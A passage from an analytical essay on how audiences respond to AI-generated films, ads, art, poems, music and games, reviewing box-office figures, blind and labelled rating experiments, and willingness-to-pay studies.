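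Opening-weekend sales also don't reflect the reaction of people who discover the AI in the cinema. Nick Rampe, the viewer who found the animated segment off-putting, noticed it only after he had taken his seat. His disappointment could reduce later sales if he warned his friends, but by then they could also have read the bad reviews.

### *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*

David Fincher's film, written by Quentin Tarantino and starring Brad Pitt, is a more useful comparison because it had good early reviews. Complaints began on 19 November 2026, after early screenings. The filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso wrote that it contained "some of the most blatant and egregious AI use" he had seen in a studio film. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) lists what Tomasso noticed: faces that changed mid-scene, strange physics, and AI-generated signs,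 fire and traffic. He said AI was visible even in the trailer, which shows two people riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding reins for horses behind them.

Fincher defended the technology and has since acknowledged using it in the film, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher "could see" Cliff Booth being his last movie*. *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of." If he is right, viewers are complaining only about the shots that failed, and they accepted many others without knowing AI was used.

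The film opened over Thanksgiving weekend and again finished eighth. GeekRadar's *Cliff Booth opened in eighth place* (2026) compares its takings with those of two other new releases.

| Film | North American cinemas | Friday to Sunday | Average per cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Focker-in-Law* | 3,382 | $26.44 million | $7,818 |
| *Hexed* | 3,725 | $20.0 million | $5,369 |
| *Cliff Booth* | 252 | $2.65 million | $10,516 |

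Neither the film's eighth place nor its average, the highest of the three, measures what audiences thought of the AI, though an opponent of AI could cite the first as a failure and a supporter could cite the second as a success. Netflix had released the film only on IMAX screens, for two weeks, so most cinemas had no tickets to sell. Chitwood (2026) reports in *Cinemark CEO Explains Why Chain Won't Play Netflix's 'Cliff Booth'* that by 3 November, more than two weeks before the complaints, Cinemark's chief executive had explained why his chain would not show it. The chains that refused the film were wary because it would reach Netflix about a month after its cinema release, according to The A.V. Club's *IMAX's CEO doesn't understand the Cliff Booth hubbub*.

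The average per cinema is also hard to interpret, because IMAX tickets often cost more and the figure doesn't show how many seats were on sale or how many were filled. With so few cinemas, the film's keenest fans could have filled the seats before casual viewers had to decide whether to go. Still, the strong average shows that the complaints didn't empty the cinemas.

The film reaches Netflix on 23 December. Far more people will then be able to watch it, at no extra charge to subscribers. The viewing figures will include anyone who watches half of it to look for AI mistakes. Cancelling in protest against AI would mean giving up everything else on Netflix.

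### Hank Green's followers

In August 2026 the science educator Hank Green, one of the best-liked creators on YouTube, used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. Chatbots use the phrase so often that some of his fans suspected him of reading an AI-written script. Green denied this but said he had used AI in his research. According to Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, the reaction was so strong that he posted a long response on Reddit within days.

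These critics knew Green's speech well enough to notice four odd words, so they were not strangers who had come to attack an AI company. They also objected to a much milder use of AI than Roth's or Coca-Cola's, since by Green's account no AI-generated material appeared on screen. People who follow an educator for his judgement may feel that using AI for research replaces some of that judgement, even if every fact in the video is correct.

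The dispute suggests that audiences are more sensitive to AI when they feel close to the person who made the work, but it doesn't show how many of Green's viewers felt that way. The fans who discuss his videos on Reddit are probably among his most devoted, and casual viewers of the same video might never have heard about the argument.

### Whether silent people are indifferent

The evidence supports the claim that only a small share of the audience complains, but gives much less support to the claim that everyone else is indifferent. If National Research Group's sample is representative, AI would make tens of millions of Americans less interested in a film, while Sprout Social counted fewer than 40,000 messages about the most discussed Christmas campaign of 2025. Most people who dislike AI in entertainment have evidently not complained about any particular work.

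The dislike also extends well beyond activists and artists. Gallup's poll on advertising found it across party lines, and Cheng treats Rampe's reaction as typical of a broader opposition. The evidence for a silent, indifferent public is strongest in music, but even there more than a third of Pew's respondents expected to like an AI song less.

These polls don't necessarily contradict System1's positive panel results, because the respondents had different information. Pollsters told people that AI was involved and asked how they would feel, while System1 showed people a cheerful film and asked how they felt. Most of those viewers were thinking about Christmas. Many people could honestly give both answers. A viewer who enjoys the sloths and the red lorries may be disappointed to learn that Coca-Cola made them with AI, but perhaps not enough to change what she drinks.

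People who seem indifferent to the use of AI may therefore just not know about it, and a few attentive critics can inform them. Roth had denied using AI, and people who had noticed nothing wrong with the trailer learned the truth because a few others had looked closely and kept asking.

### How a minority influences firms

Critics who spend more than other people can matter to a business far out of proportion to their numbers. A video creator with 100,000 regular viewers might earn $5,000 a month from advertising and another $5,000 from 1,000 supporters who pay $5 each. If 500 of those supporters leave over his use of AI, he loses half a percent of his audience and about a quarter of his income. A survey of all his viewers would barely show the change. The same applies to musicians who rely on concert tickets and vinyl, or to illustrators who sell expensive prints to a few collectors.

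Reviewers can influence people who have no opinion about AI. A parent choosing a film may not care how the director made the animation, but may still avoid one that reviewers call lazy. *Real horror slop* (Fear, 2026) quotes one verdict on *Ice Cream Man*: "That's not horror, that's just giving up."

Awards depend on an even smaller group. Most Oscar voters work in film, so they have a professional stake in AI that ordinary ticket buyers lack. A studio that makes a prestigious film partly to win prizes needs their approval even if the public accepts its use of AI.

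Studios also have to attract people to make their films. One of the complaints about *Cliff Booth* came from someone who claimed to work in visual effects. If enough experienced artists refuse to join a production that uses AI, the studio will have to pay more or accept less experienced staff, whatever its audience thinks. This pressure will weaken as AI improves and studios need fewer skilled people to correct its mistakes.

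Businesses may also respond to a controversy before they know whether it has cost anyone money. According to Cobb, many creators and the companies that work with them began to reconsider their use of AI after the dispute over Green. A sponsor has little reason to find out how much of a creator's audience an angry Reddit thread represents when it can choose another creator.

Coca-Cola's AI-generated advertisements had received top scores from ordinary viewers for two years, which appeared to meet Thakar's standard of a happy majority. ElDessouky had also said that the company would keep using AI because of its results. Yet *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company moved away from AI-generated advertisements for its Christmas campaign. The new advertisements, called "Enjoy Joy", show families and friends taking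 part in seasonal activities. Companies change their Christmas campaigns for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that the critics forced the decision.

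## Ratings when the maker is hidden and when it is named

System1's viewers gave Coca-Cola's advertisements top marks, but many of them may not have known that AI was involved. Researchers use two methods to measure how much that knowledge matters. In a blind test, people rate a work without being told who or what made it, though they can still guess. In a label experiment, researchers show people the same work and change only what they say about its maker, so any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the label.

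### The AI Art Turing Test

The picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed first appeared on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called it the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. Of the 50 pictures, 24 were well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to contemporary digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and Alexander left out AI pictures with obvious defects such as garbled text or malformed hands.

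The median score was 60%. On average, people mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and correctly identified 63% of the human ones. Expertise helped only a little. People who called art their job or greatest passion averaged 67%, compared with 59% for people who knew almost nothing about it.

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 reanalysis covered the 9,152 of 11,123 respondents who named a favourite picture and had also judged who made it. The most popular choice was the AI picture *Riverside Cafe*, which 69% of all respondents believed a human had made. The reanalysis also compared respondents' favourites with the opinion of AI art "on an artistic level" that they gave at the end of the test.

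| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | AI-made favourites believed to be human | Favourite was AI-made and believed to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The group most hostile to AI art picked an AI image as their favourite only five points less often than the 52% expected by chance. They scored 64% on the whole test, the best of the five groups, but correctly identified only 20% of their own AI-made favourites, partly because they chose AI pictures that looked human-made to other people too.

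The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and they were probably more interested in AI than most people. Alexander had also picked pictures that were hard to tell apart. Many of the careless AI images on social media would be easier to spot, although generators have improved since 2024.

### Why people think their favourites are human

Respondents judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time. Other people judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. That comparison could mislead, because some people call nearly everything human and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated an equation with a separate term for each person and each picture:

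chance of judging a picture human = this person's general tendency + this picture's general appearance + 22.1 points if it is the person's favourite

Suppose Anna calls 42% of pictures human-made, ten points below the average respondent. Since 69% of people call *Riverside Cafe* human-made, Anna's chance of doing so is about ten points lower, or 59%. If it is her favourite, her chance rises to about 81%. The link between favouring a picture and calling it human-made was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points.

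The equation can't account for Anna's personal reaction to a particular picture, so it doesn't show what causes the link. She may like the café more because she believes a person painted it, which would be a human premium based on her own guess. In that case the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 25 points in the most hostile group and 17 in the most favourable. Respondents also named their favourite after making all their guesses, so opponents of AI art could have limited their choice to pictures they already believed were human.

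Anna might instead reason in the other direction, taking her pleasure in a picture as a sign that somebody with feelings made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference, and it would explain why the link persists among people who admire AI art. Some respondents gave this reason themselves. When they explained a verdict by mentioning qualities such as beauty, emotion or creativity, the verdict was "human" 80% of the time. But only 1.7% of explanations mentioned such qualities, while 14% mentioned technical clues such as badly drawn hands. People may make the inference without noticing, since the link was just as strong among respondents who said they mainly looked for small errors as among those who said they treated good art as human.

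Recognition is a weaker explanation for the link. People who have seen a famous painting before may both love it and know who painted it. But the link was 23 points among people who had seen none of the pictures, and it was almost the same size for AI-made and human-made favourites. It is still possible that Anna senses a purpose in the café scene, which makes her both like it and credit it to a person.

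A viewer may also want her answers to agree, since it is awkward to call a picture machine-made and then pick it as a favourite. In a 2018 experiment, Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues had 65 people rate 60 images and sort them into human-made and computer-generated. People gave lower ratings to the images they took for computer-generated, whichever task came first. A wish for consistency could produce that result, but so could the other explanations. To separate the explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest telling viewers that some of their pleasure comes from something else, such as pleasant music in the room. The link between pleasure and belief about the maker should then weaken if people use their pleasure as evidence of who or what made the image, but not if the belief creates the pleasure.

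Whatever its cause, the link can keep a person who dislikes AI art from changing her mind, because she may credit an AI picture she loves to a human.

### Poems without a poet's name

In a poetry experiment published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. They told one group of readers that named poets had written the poems and another that an AI program had. They told a third group, of 230 people, nothing about who wrote them. This group first rated each poem on 14 qualities and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it.

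When readers weren't told who wrote the poems, they preferred the AI ones. On a seven-point scale of quality, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. Readers also called 61% of the AI poems human, but only 55% of the human poems, so they did worse than chance at telling them apart. Chaucer and Eliot are hard to follow on a first reading, and ChatGPT's poems were probably easier.

Readers who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than readers who believed an AI program had written them. With truthful labels, the human poems would still be roughly 0.3 points behind the AI poems, since the labels would offset only 0.81 of the 1.12-point gap. This estimate assumes that the labels affect both sets of poems equally. Some of the 0.81-point difference may also reflect fame, since the human label named a known poet.

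When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the third group, they again found that people credited humans with the work they liked. Each extra point a reader gave a poem raised the chance of a "human" verdict by 11.5 percentage points, and the effect was almost the same for AI and human poems. Readers rated each poem before judging who wrote it, so they were not fitting their ratings to a verdict they had already given, but they could still have formed a suspicion about the author while reading.

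Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found the same pattern with pictures. Their 201 participants could not reliably tell AI images from human-made ones and liked the AI images more, but gave lower scores to images they believed were AI-made.

These results don't mean that AI poems or pictures are better in general, since the outcome depends on which works the researchers choose.

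### What Deezer's 97% measures

The 97% failure rate in Deezer's 2025 listening test seems much worse than the results of the picture test. According to Wendel, Ipsos played people two fully AI-generated tracks and one that wasn't, and asked them to decide whether each was fully AI-generated.

The figure is so high partly because a listener apparently had to get all three tracks right. If Alexander had scored his test the same way, using only three pictures, a person with a 60% chance of getting each one right would have failed 78% of the time, and he could have reported that 78% of people can't tell AI art from human art.

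Strict marking doesn't fully explain the low pass rate, because guessing should have produced more passes. The pass rate expected from guessing depends on the answer choices, which Deezer's announcement doesn't list.

| Possible format | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|
| Pick the one human track out of three | 33.3% |
| Answer "AI" or "human" for each track | 12.5% |
| Answer "AI", "human" or "don't know" for each track | 3.7% |

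The announcement's description fits the second format best. In that case, about 1,125 of the 9,000 listeners would have passed if everyone had guessed at random, but only about 270 did. The gap is far too large to be chance, so listeners must have made systematic errors on these tracks, perhaps because they assumed that most music is human. If each listener had a 20% chance of spotting each AI track and a 75% chance of recognising the human one, 3% would pass. However, if the survey also offered "don't know", random answers would produce a similar result.

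The 97% figure is also a poor measure of how often people were right. Someone who called all three tracks AI would have judged two of them correctly and still failed. With a 3% pass rate, anywhere from 3% to 68% of answers could have been correct.

The choice of music also limits the result. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three samples were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Listeners might do better or worse with a current pop singer whose voice they know. The test shows that good AI rock can fool most people, but estimating how often AI music in general does so would take many more tracks.

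### Experiments that change only the label

In *Humans versus AI*, an early label experiment, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people the same 30 AI-made paintings from the website Artbreeder, half of them abstract. For each person, a computer randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created". Each painting therefore carried both labels across the group, so the quality of the paintings could not explain any difference in ratings between the two labels.

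People gave human-labelled paintings higher scores on all four questions. The table gives the gap as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The last column converts *d* into the approximate chance that a randomly chosen score for a human-labelled painting is higher than one for an AI-labelled painting. That chance would be 50% if the label had no effect.

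| Question | Cohen's *d* | Chance that the human-labelled score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 | 55% |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 | 56% |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 | 63% |
| How much money is it worth? | 0.61 | 67% |

The label barely changed how much people liked a painting but clearly changed what they thought it was worth. A second experiment with 148 people reproduced the main findings.

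Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found a similar pattern in six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images on qualities such as colour, emotion, skill and expense. The AI label lowered the combined score (*d* = 0.51), and the largest drop was in how expensive the images seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the images apart without the labels.

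Bellaiche and colleagues seem to have calculated *d* differently, so their 0.17 for liking is not directly comparable with the 0.51 here. The 0.51 matches the average gap divided by how much that gap varied between people, which usually gives a larger number. Calculated that way, their figures would be 0.22 for liking and 0.82 for worth.

Early evidence on music points in the same direction. Daniel Shank and colleagues (2023) played listeners excerpts by human composers and asked them to guess whether a person or an AI had written each one. Listeners preferred the excerpts they credited to people. In another early experiment, described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), participants felt less awe at a piece of music when it was labeled as AI-made.

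### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combines the results of experiments on AI labels, grouped by what participants judged.

| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average penalty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Feelings and preferences, such as awe, beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Small |
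| Meaning, creativity and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

The penalty also varied widely between experiments. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that it was stronger in online studies than in laboratories and galleries, and weaker among younger people. De Rooij compares the reaction to early anxiety about photography and thinks resistance to AI art may be temporary.

The age difference is weak evidence for that. Bellaiche and colleagues found no relationship with age in their first experiment, and Pew's 2025 survey found the opposite pattern, with adults under 30 the most likely to say they would think less of an AI painting. The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024, and young people may have become more hostile since then. They may also object to AI art in principle without giving lower ratings to the particular pictures they are shown.

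The largest set of label experiments found a small penalty that was hard to remove. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing between March 2023 and June 2024. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives an average penalty of 6.2%, which would lower a score of 5 to about 4.7. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that the researchers tried to remove the penalty in tests with 27,491 participants. They compared poems with prose and stories about people with stories about aliens, and they had some readers first read articles about AI's impressive abilities, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

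Later studies still find a penalty. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards writing labelled as human. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Alexandru Popescu and colleagues, in which people rated images without knowing who had made them, then rated the same images lower after learning that AI had. Some may have lowered their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected, a risk whenever people rate the same thing twice.

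These results don't show whether the penalty is shrinking. A 6.2% drop in a rating and a 13.7-point bias are different measures of different texts, so comparing them can't show a trend. A better test would repeat one experiment every year with the same pictures, the same labels and new participants of all ages.

Readers could rate even a much better AI novel 6% lower after learning that AI wrote it, but its sales might not fall. In an experiment by Martin Abel, readers rated a story lower when it was labeled as AI-written but were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

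### Why a label lowers ratings

One proposed cause is effort. People often judge an object's quality by the work that went into it, and they assume that AI art takes little. In the experiments by Horton and colleagues, participants thought a painting had taken less time to make when it carried an AI label. In the second experiment by Bellaiche and colleagues, the label's effect on ratings of liking and beauty depended on how much effort people saw in a painting and how easily they could imagine a story in it. Chamberlain and colleagues tested the idea more directly by showing people videos of robots physically producing art, which reduced the bias against it. But a robot that physically makes art also looks more like an artist, so the videos may have changed more than how much effort people saw.

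A second explanation is authenticity, the sense that a work has a genuine connection to its maker. It could help explain why people value an original painting above an identical forgery, which effort alone would not, since a good forger also works hard. In the writing experiments, authenticity was the most consistent explanation for the lower ratings. Readers found a story less authentic when it was labeled as AI-generated, and those who found it less authentic also liked it less. This suggests that authenticity affects enjoyment, but the experiments did not vary authenticity independently, and readers who already dislike a story may rate it as less authentic for that reason.

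Other researchers emphasise the mind behind the work. If people value art as communication, a sad poem may mean less to a reader who thinks that nobody was sad. This fits the larger penalties on ratings of meaning and profundity. It also predicts that people should like AI work more when they attribute a mind to the system, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bellaiche and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hong and colleagues in which making a music algorithm seem more human led people to accept it as a musician and to appreciate its music more. In experiments by Raj and his colleagues, however, giving a writing system a name and a gender did not reliably help, perhaps because these details were not enough to convince readers that the software had feelings.

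The last explanation is that AI art threatens the belief that creativity makes humans special. Millet, Buehler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,708 people (*Defending humankind*, 2023). In one, participants compared two AI-made paintings and felt less awe at the one with the AI label. The whole difference came from people who strongly believed that only humans can be creative. This is stronger support than a general dislike of AI would be, because the explanation predicts which people should show the bias. However, Horton and colleagues found a penalty regardless of how people felt about AI in general, so a threat to human uniqueness probably isn't the only cause.

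Haverals found that AI models also favored writing labeled as human, by 34.3 points, far more than people did. The models presumably weren't defending human uniqueness. They may have learned from human writing to associate "AI-generated" with criticism, and some people may have picked up the same association without any deeper objection. Evaluators even counted the same feature for or against a text depending on its supposed author.

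If people mainly want effort or a human mind behind art, they should be more forgiving of AI-assisted work when a person does much of it. Horton and colleagues found some support for this. People valued art by a human working with AI more than art by AI alone, but less than art by a human alone. In the writing experiments, however, readers judged a story as harshly when they believed a person had used AI to write it as when they believed AI had written it alone, even though some of the stories were prize-winning human work. Perhaps they assumed that the AI had done nearly all of the writing. A label saying that the author had used AI only to check spelling might have lowered ratings less.

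### When people see AI and human work together

An AI label has more effect when people can compare the work with human-made art. In their first experiment, Horton and colleagues showed each person both kinds of label, and people rated the AI-labelled images lower on every quality, including brightness and colour. In the second, they divided 415 participants into three groups. One saw an AI label on every image, one saw no labels, and one was told that some images were AI-made but not which. The first group still thought the images less skilful and less expensive than the unlabelled group did, but differences in qualities such as colourfulness and complexity were no longer statistically significant.

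People told that some of the images were AI-made also gave the images lower ratings for skill than people who had heard nothing about AI. A human artist whose picture appeared under such a notice could therefore lose some credit for it.

In later experiments, Horton and colleagues found that people rated a painting labelled as human-made higher when they had just seen one labelled as AI-made than when they had just seen another labelled as human-made. This held for a wider set of images in a representative sample of 709 Americans. So part of the human premium is a gain for human work rather than a loss for AI work. Suppose a human painting scores 5 in an all-human gallery and an AI painting scores 4.8 in an all-AI one. If the human painting rises to 5.3 when the two hang together and the AI painting stays at 4.8, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

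*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a related finding, the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe the text around them is a mix of AI-written and human-written. A likely reason is that the mix makes distrust useful for choosing. If every listing on a site is AI-written, distrusting all of them doesn't help a customer pick one.

Amazon's bookshop is a mixed setting of this kind, and most of its books have no reliable information about whether AI helped to write them. Dibia studied 863 reviews of bestsellers that gave one to three stars. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of these reviews overall, and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. Gardening books came next, at 5.7%, partly because reviewers noticed AI-generated pictures and authors who did not seem to exist.

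Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content than other critics did. Suspicion may have lowered their ratings, but a shallow book can also make readers suspicious. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean bland writing. In the picture test, people did the reverse and credited humans with the work they loved. The human author of a dull gardening guide could also be accused of using AI, and shoppers who read the accusation would usually have no way to check it.

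## Experiments in which people pay

*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people will pay for AI-generated text, argues that rating scales measure attitudes well but predict behaviour poorly because respondents lose nothing by their answers. If a reader gives a story five out of ten instead of six because AI wrote it, the lower score may be her honest opinion of the story, but it may also express disapproval or reflect a guess at what the researchers want. Having to spend her own money to act on her preference gives her a reason to consider how much it matters to her.

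### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

Buyers have a reason to understate the most they would pay if a researcher will charge them whatever amount they name. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a method that avoids this problem. The buyer states her maximum price, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the random price is lower than her maximum, she buys the item at the random price. If it is higher, she does not buy it. Her answer therefore affects whether she buys the item but not how much she pays for it.

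Suppose playing a game is worth 40 cents to Maria, and the random price can be anything from 0 to 100 cents. The table shows how many cents she gains if she states her true value, understates it or overstates it.

| Random price | She states 20 cents | She states 40 cents | She states 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| 30 cents | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 0 | -10 |
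| 70 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Maria understates her value as 20 cents, she misses a bargain when the price is 30 cents. If she overstates it as 60 cents, she may pay 50 cents for something worth 40 to her. She never does better by misstating her value, whatever the price. If all prices are equally likely, she gains 8 cents on average by stating 40 cents and 6 cents by stating 20 or 60.

Small mistakes cost very little, though. Maria's average loss in dollars is half the square of her error, so being wrong by 5 cents costs her about an eighth of a cent. She has reason to avoid wild exaggeration but little reason to work out her exact value, so the answers are noisy.

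Some people also misunderstand the rule. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites research in which the method failed with inexperienced participants. Researchers therefore often include practice questions. Before bidding for subscriptions to AI models in *PRISM-X* (2026), participants had to work out what two imaginary bidders would pay. Misunderstanding matters less when researchers compare two labels, because people who misread the rule will probably misread it the same way for both.

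### Buying a minute of a computer game

Conlon and Schwardmann used this mechanism in three studies, published in October 2026, with 1,025 Americans. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Together, their participants and an AI designed more than 1,600 small computer games.

In the first study, 296 people designed three games each. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a falling-block game like Tetris, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote it. They tested the game between messages. For the AI-designed games, a language model received one instruction to make the same kind of basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of ideas, which the same coding agent carried out. Unlike the human designers, the AI could not test the game or revise it.

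The same people, now as buyers, tried a designed game and the basic game it came from. They then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the designed game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. They offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by AI alone and $0.37 for games designed by people working with AI. These are substantial amounts for a minute of entertainment, since an average American cinema ticket works out at about $0.18 a minute.

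The other two studies tested whether professionals would do better. In the second, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators designed games. In the third, 549 new buyers made offers for a mixture of professional, amateur and AI games. The professionals' games also attracted lower offers than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers found the AI games more fun, creative and polished. One reason may be that the AI supplied more ideas. Its single message averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game and amateurs 60.

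The designers expected to beat the AI but lost. Before seeing its ideas, amateurs predicted that its games would earn 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's ideas.

These results concern quality. To find out whether buyers would pay extra for a human designer, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them who had designed each game and left the others to guess. Across all the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI games when the designer was hidden and 6.0 cents more when it was named. The human premium is the difference between these two gaps, counted as human minus AI:

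human premium = (−6.0) − (−6.8) = 0.8 cents

If naming the designer had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 79% of the time (p = 0.79). The buyers without labels could not tell the AI games from the human ones. On average, they gave the AI games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and the human games a 58.2% chance. The buyers with labels had paid attention to them, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of the games.

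### How large a premium the experiment could have missed

The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 cents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 7 cents. The estimate of 0.8 cents therefore does not prove that the true premium is close to zero.

| Data | AI advantage, designer hidden | AI advantage, designer named | Estimated human premium | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
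| All studies | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents | -5 to 7 cents |
| First study only | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents | -4 to 13 cents |

A 7-cent premium would be nearly a fifth of the average offer for a human-designed game. In the large set of writing experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, an AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%. The same percentage of a 37-cent offer would be about 2.3 cents, too small for this experiment to detect. The experiment shows more clearly that any premium was too small to make up for the difference in quality, since buyers who knew which games were AI-designed still offered significantly more for them.

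The third study also gave some buyers a very cheap way to support human designers. These buyers learned that a game's designer would receive a bonus equal to the full amount the buyer stated. A buyer who overstated her value by 10 cents would have lost half a cent on average and given the designer 10 cents. Yet the human games did no better in this group than among buyers who knew that their answer would not affect the designer's pay. Few buyers may have realised how little it would cost them to help, but the result gives no sign of a strong wish to reward human work.

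But it was a weak test of whether people value human craft, because the human designer was a stranger who had typed three short messages to an AI. The buyers knew this, and those in the first study had just done the same job themselves. Buyers in both studies also got nothing they could keep, show to a friend or play again.

Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, and are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books. They also suggest that buyers might prefer human work if they became familiar with individual designers. But some features of the experiment favoured the humans. Buyers in the first study knew how much effort a game took, and the AI had only one attempt.

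### The end of a short story

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the acclaimed American writer Jason Brown. All 654 participants read about Brown's career and then began the same story. Half believed that he had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

Participants read a story that stopped as a professor began to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment. To read the end, they could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of work transcribing text. A random draw decided which offer counted and how much money or work was required. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but average offers from participants who saw the label and those who didn't differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work.

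Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them said it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to offers of money or work. These readers seem to have sincerely preferred human authorship but misjudged how much it affected what they would pay.

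The AI label may still have modestly reduced both enjoyment and payment, even though the effect was visible only in the ratings. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered an average of 4.8 cents more to finish it. At that rate, the lower ratings caused by the label would reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents, from an average of around 18 cents. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size.

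Readers were also halfway through the story when they made their offers, and by then some just wanted to know what the professor would do. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that people might be less willing to start a story if they knew AI had written it. In their experiment, the AI label reduced the time participants spent reading by only about 2%.

### Songs that lose value when listeners learn their origin

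The clearest evidence that an AI label can lower willingness to pay comes from music. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) studied 1,248 German-speaking people who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. The experiment varied whether a song came from a person or an AI and whether listeners knew. When listeners did not know, they slightly preferred the AI songs and valued both kinds equally. When they knew AI was involved, they liked the music less and were willing to pay less for it.

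*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to pop listeners. In a separate experiment using only electronic dance music, the same researchers found that telling listeners a track was AI-generated did not lower their evaluations, with or without vocals. Listeners may hear a pop song as a singer's account of her own life and so care whether she exists, whereas many dance tracks come from producers whose lives and faces the audience hardly knows.

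The article does not specify whether listeners had to pay the amounts they named, so these prices may be hypothetical. Even experiments that use the right mechanism can have weak incentives. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, for example, participants bid for AI-written text under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule, but the researchers concluded that the bids were hypothetical or only weakly tied to real payment.

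Results may also differ depending on whether people try the work before deciding. *Liking Without Endorsing*, a series of experiments on AI music, concludes that knowing who made a song affects people's judgements of its quality less once they have heard it. The buyers of games and the readers of the short story had also sampled what they were buying. But this cannot fully explain why their results differed from those of the pop music experiment, because the listeners there had heard the songs too.

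### Auctions of pictures

In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered a plan to sell human and AI pictures in laboratory auctions. They first tested a range of pictures online and kept those whose origin people could not detect. Their 2025 working paper on the auctions is titled *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

A later plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes a larger online version for about 1,000 British adults. Participants receive £12 and, in groups of four, bid for ten items. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a participant's bid affects whether she gets the item but not the price she pays, so she does best by bidding what it is worth to her.

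The items are small art prints or mugs printed with haiku, which people can display or give away, unlike a minute of a game. The plan's hypothesis is that people will bid less for AI versions of both. Lane, Pickard and colleagues reported indifference between human and AI production in 2025, but they have since returned to the comparison in *A Silver Lining?* (2026).

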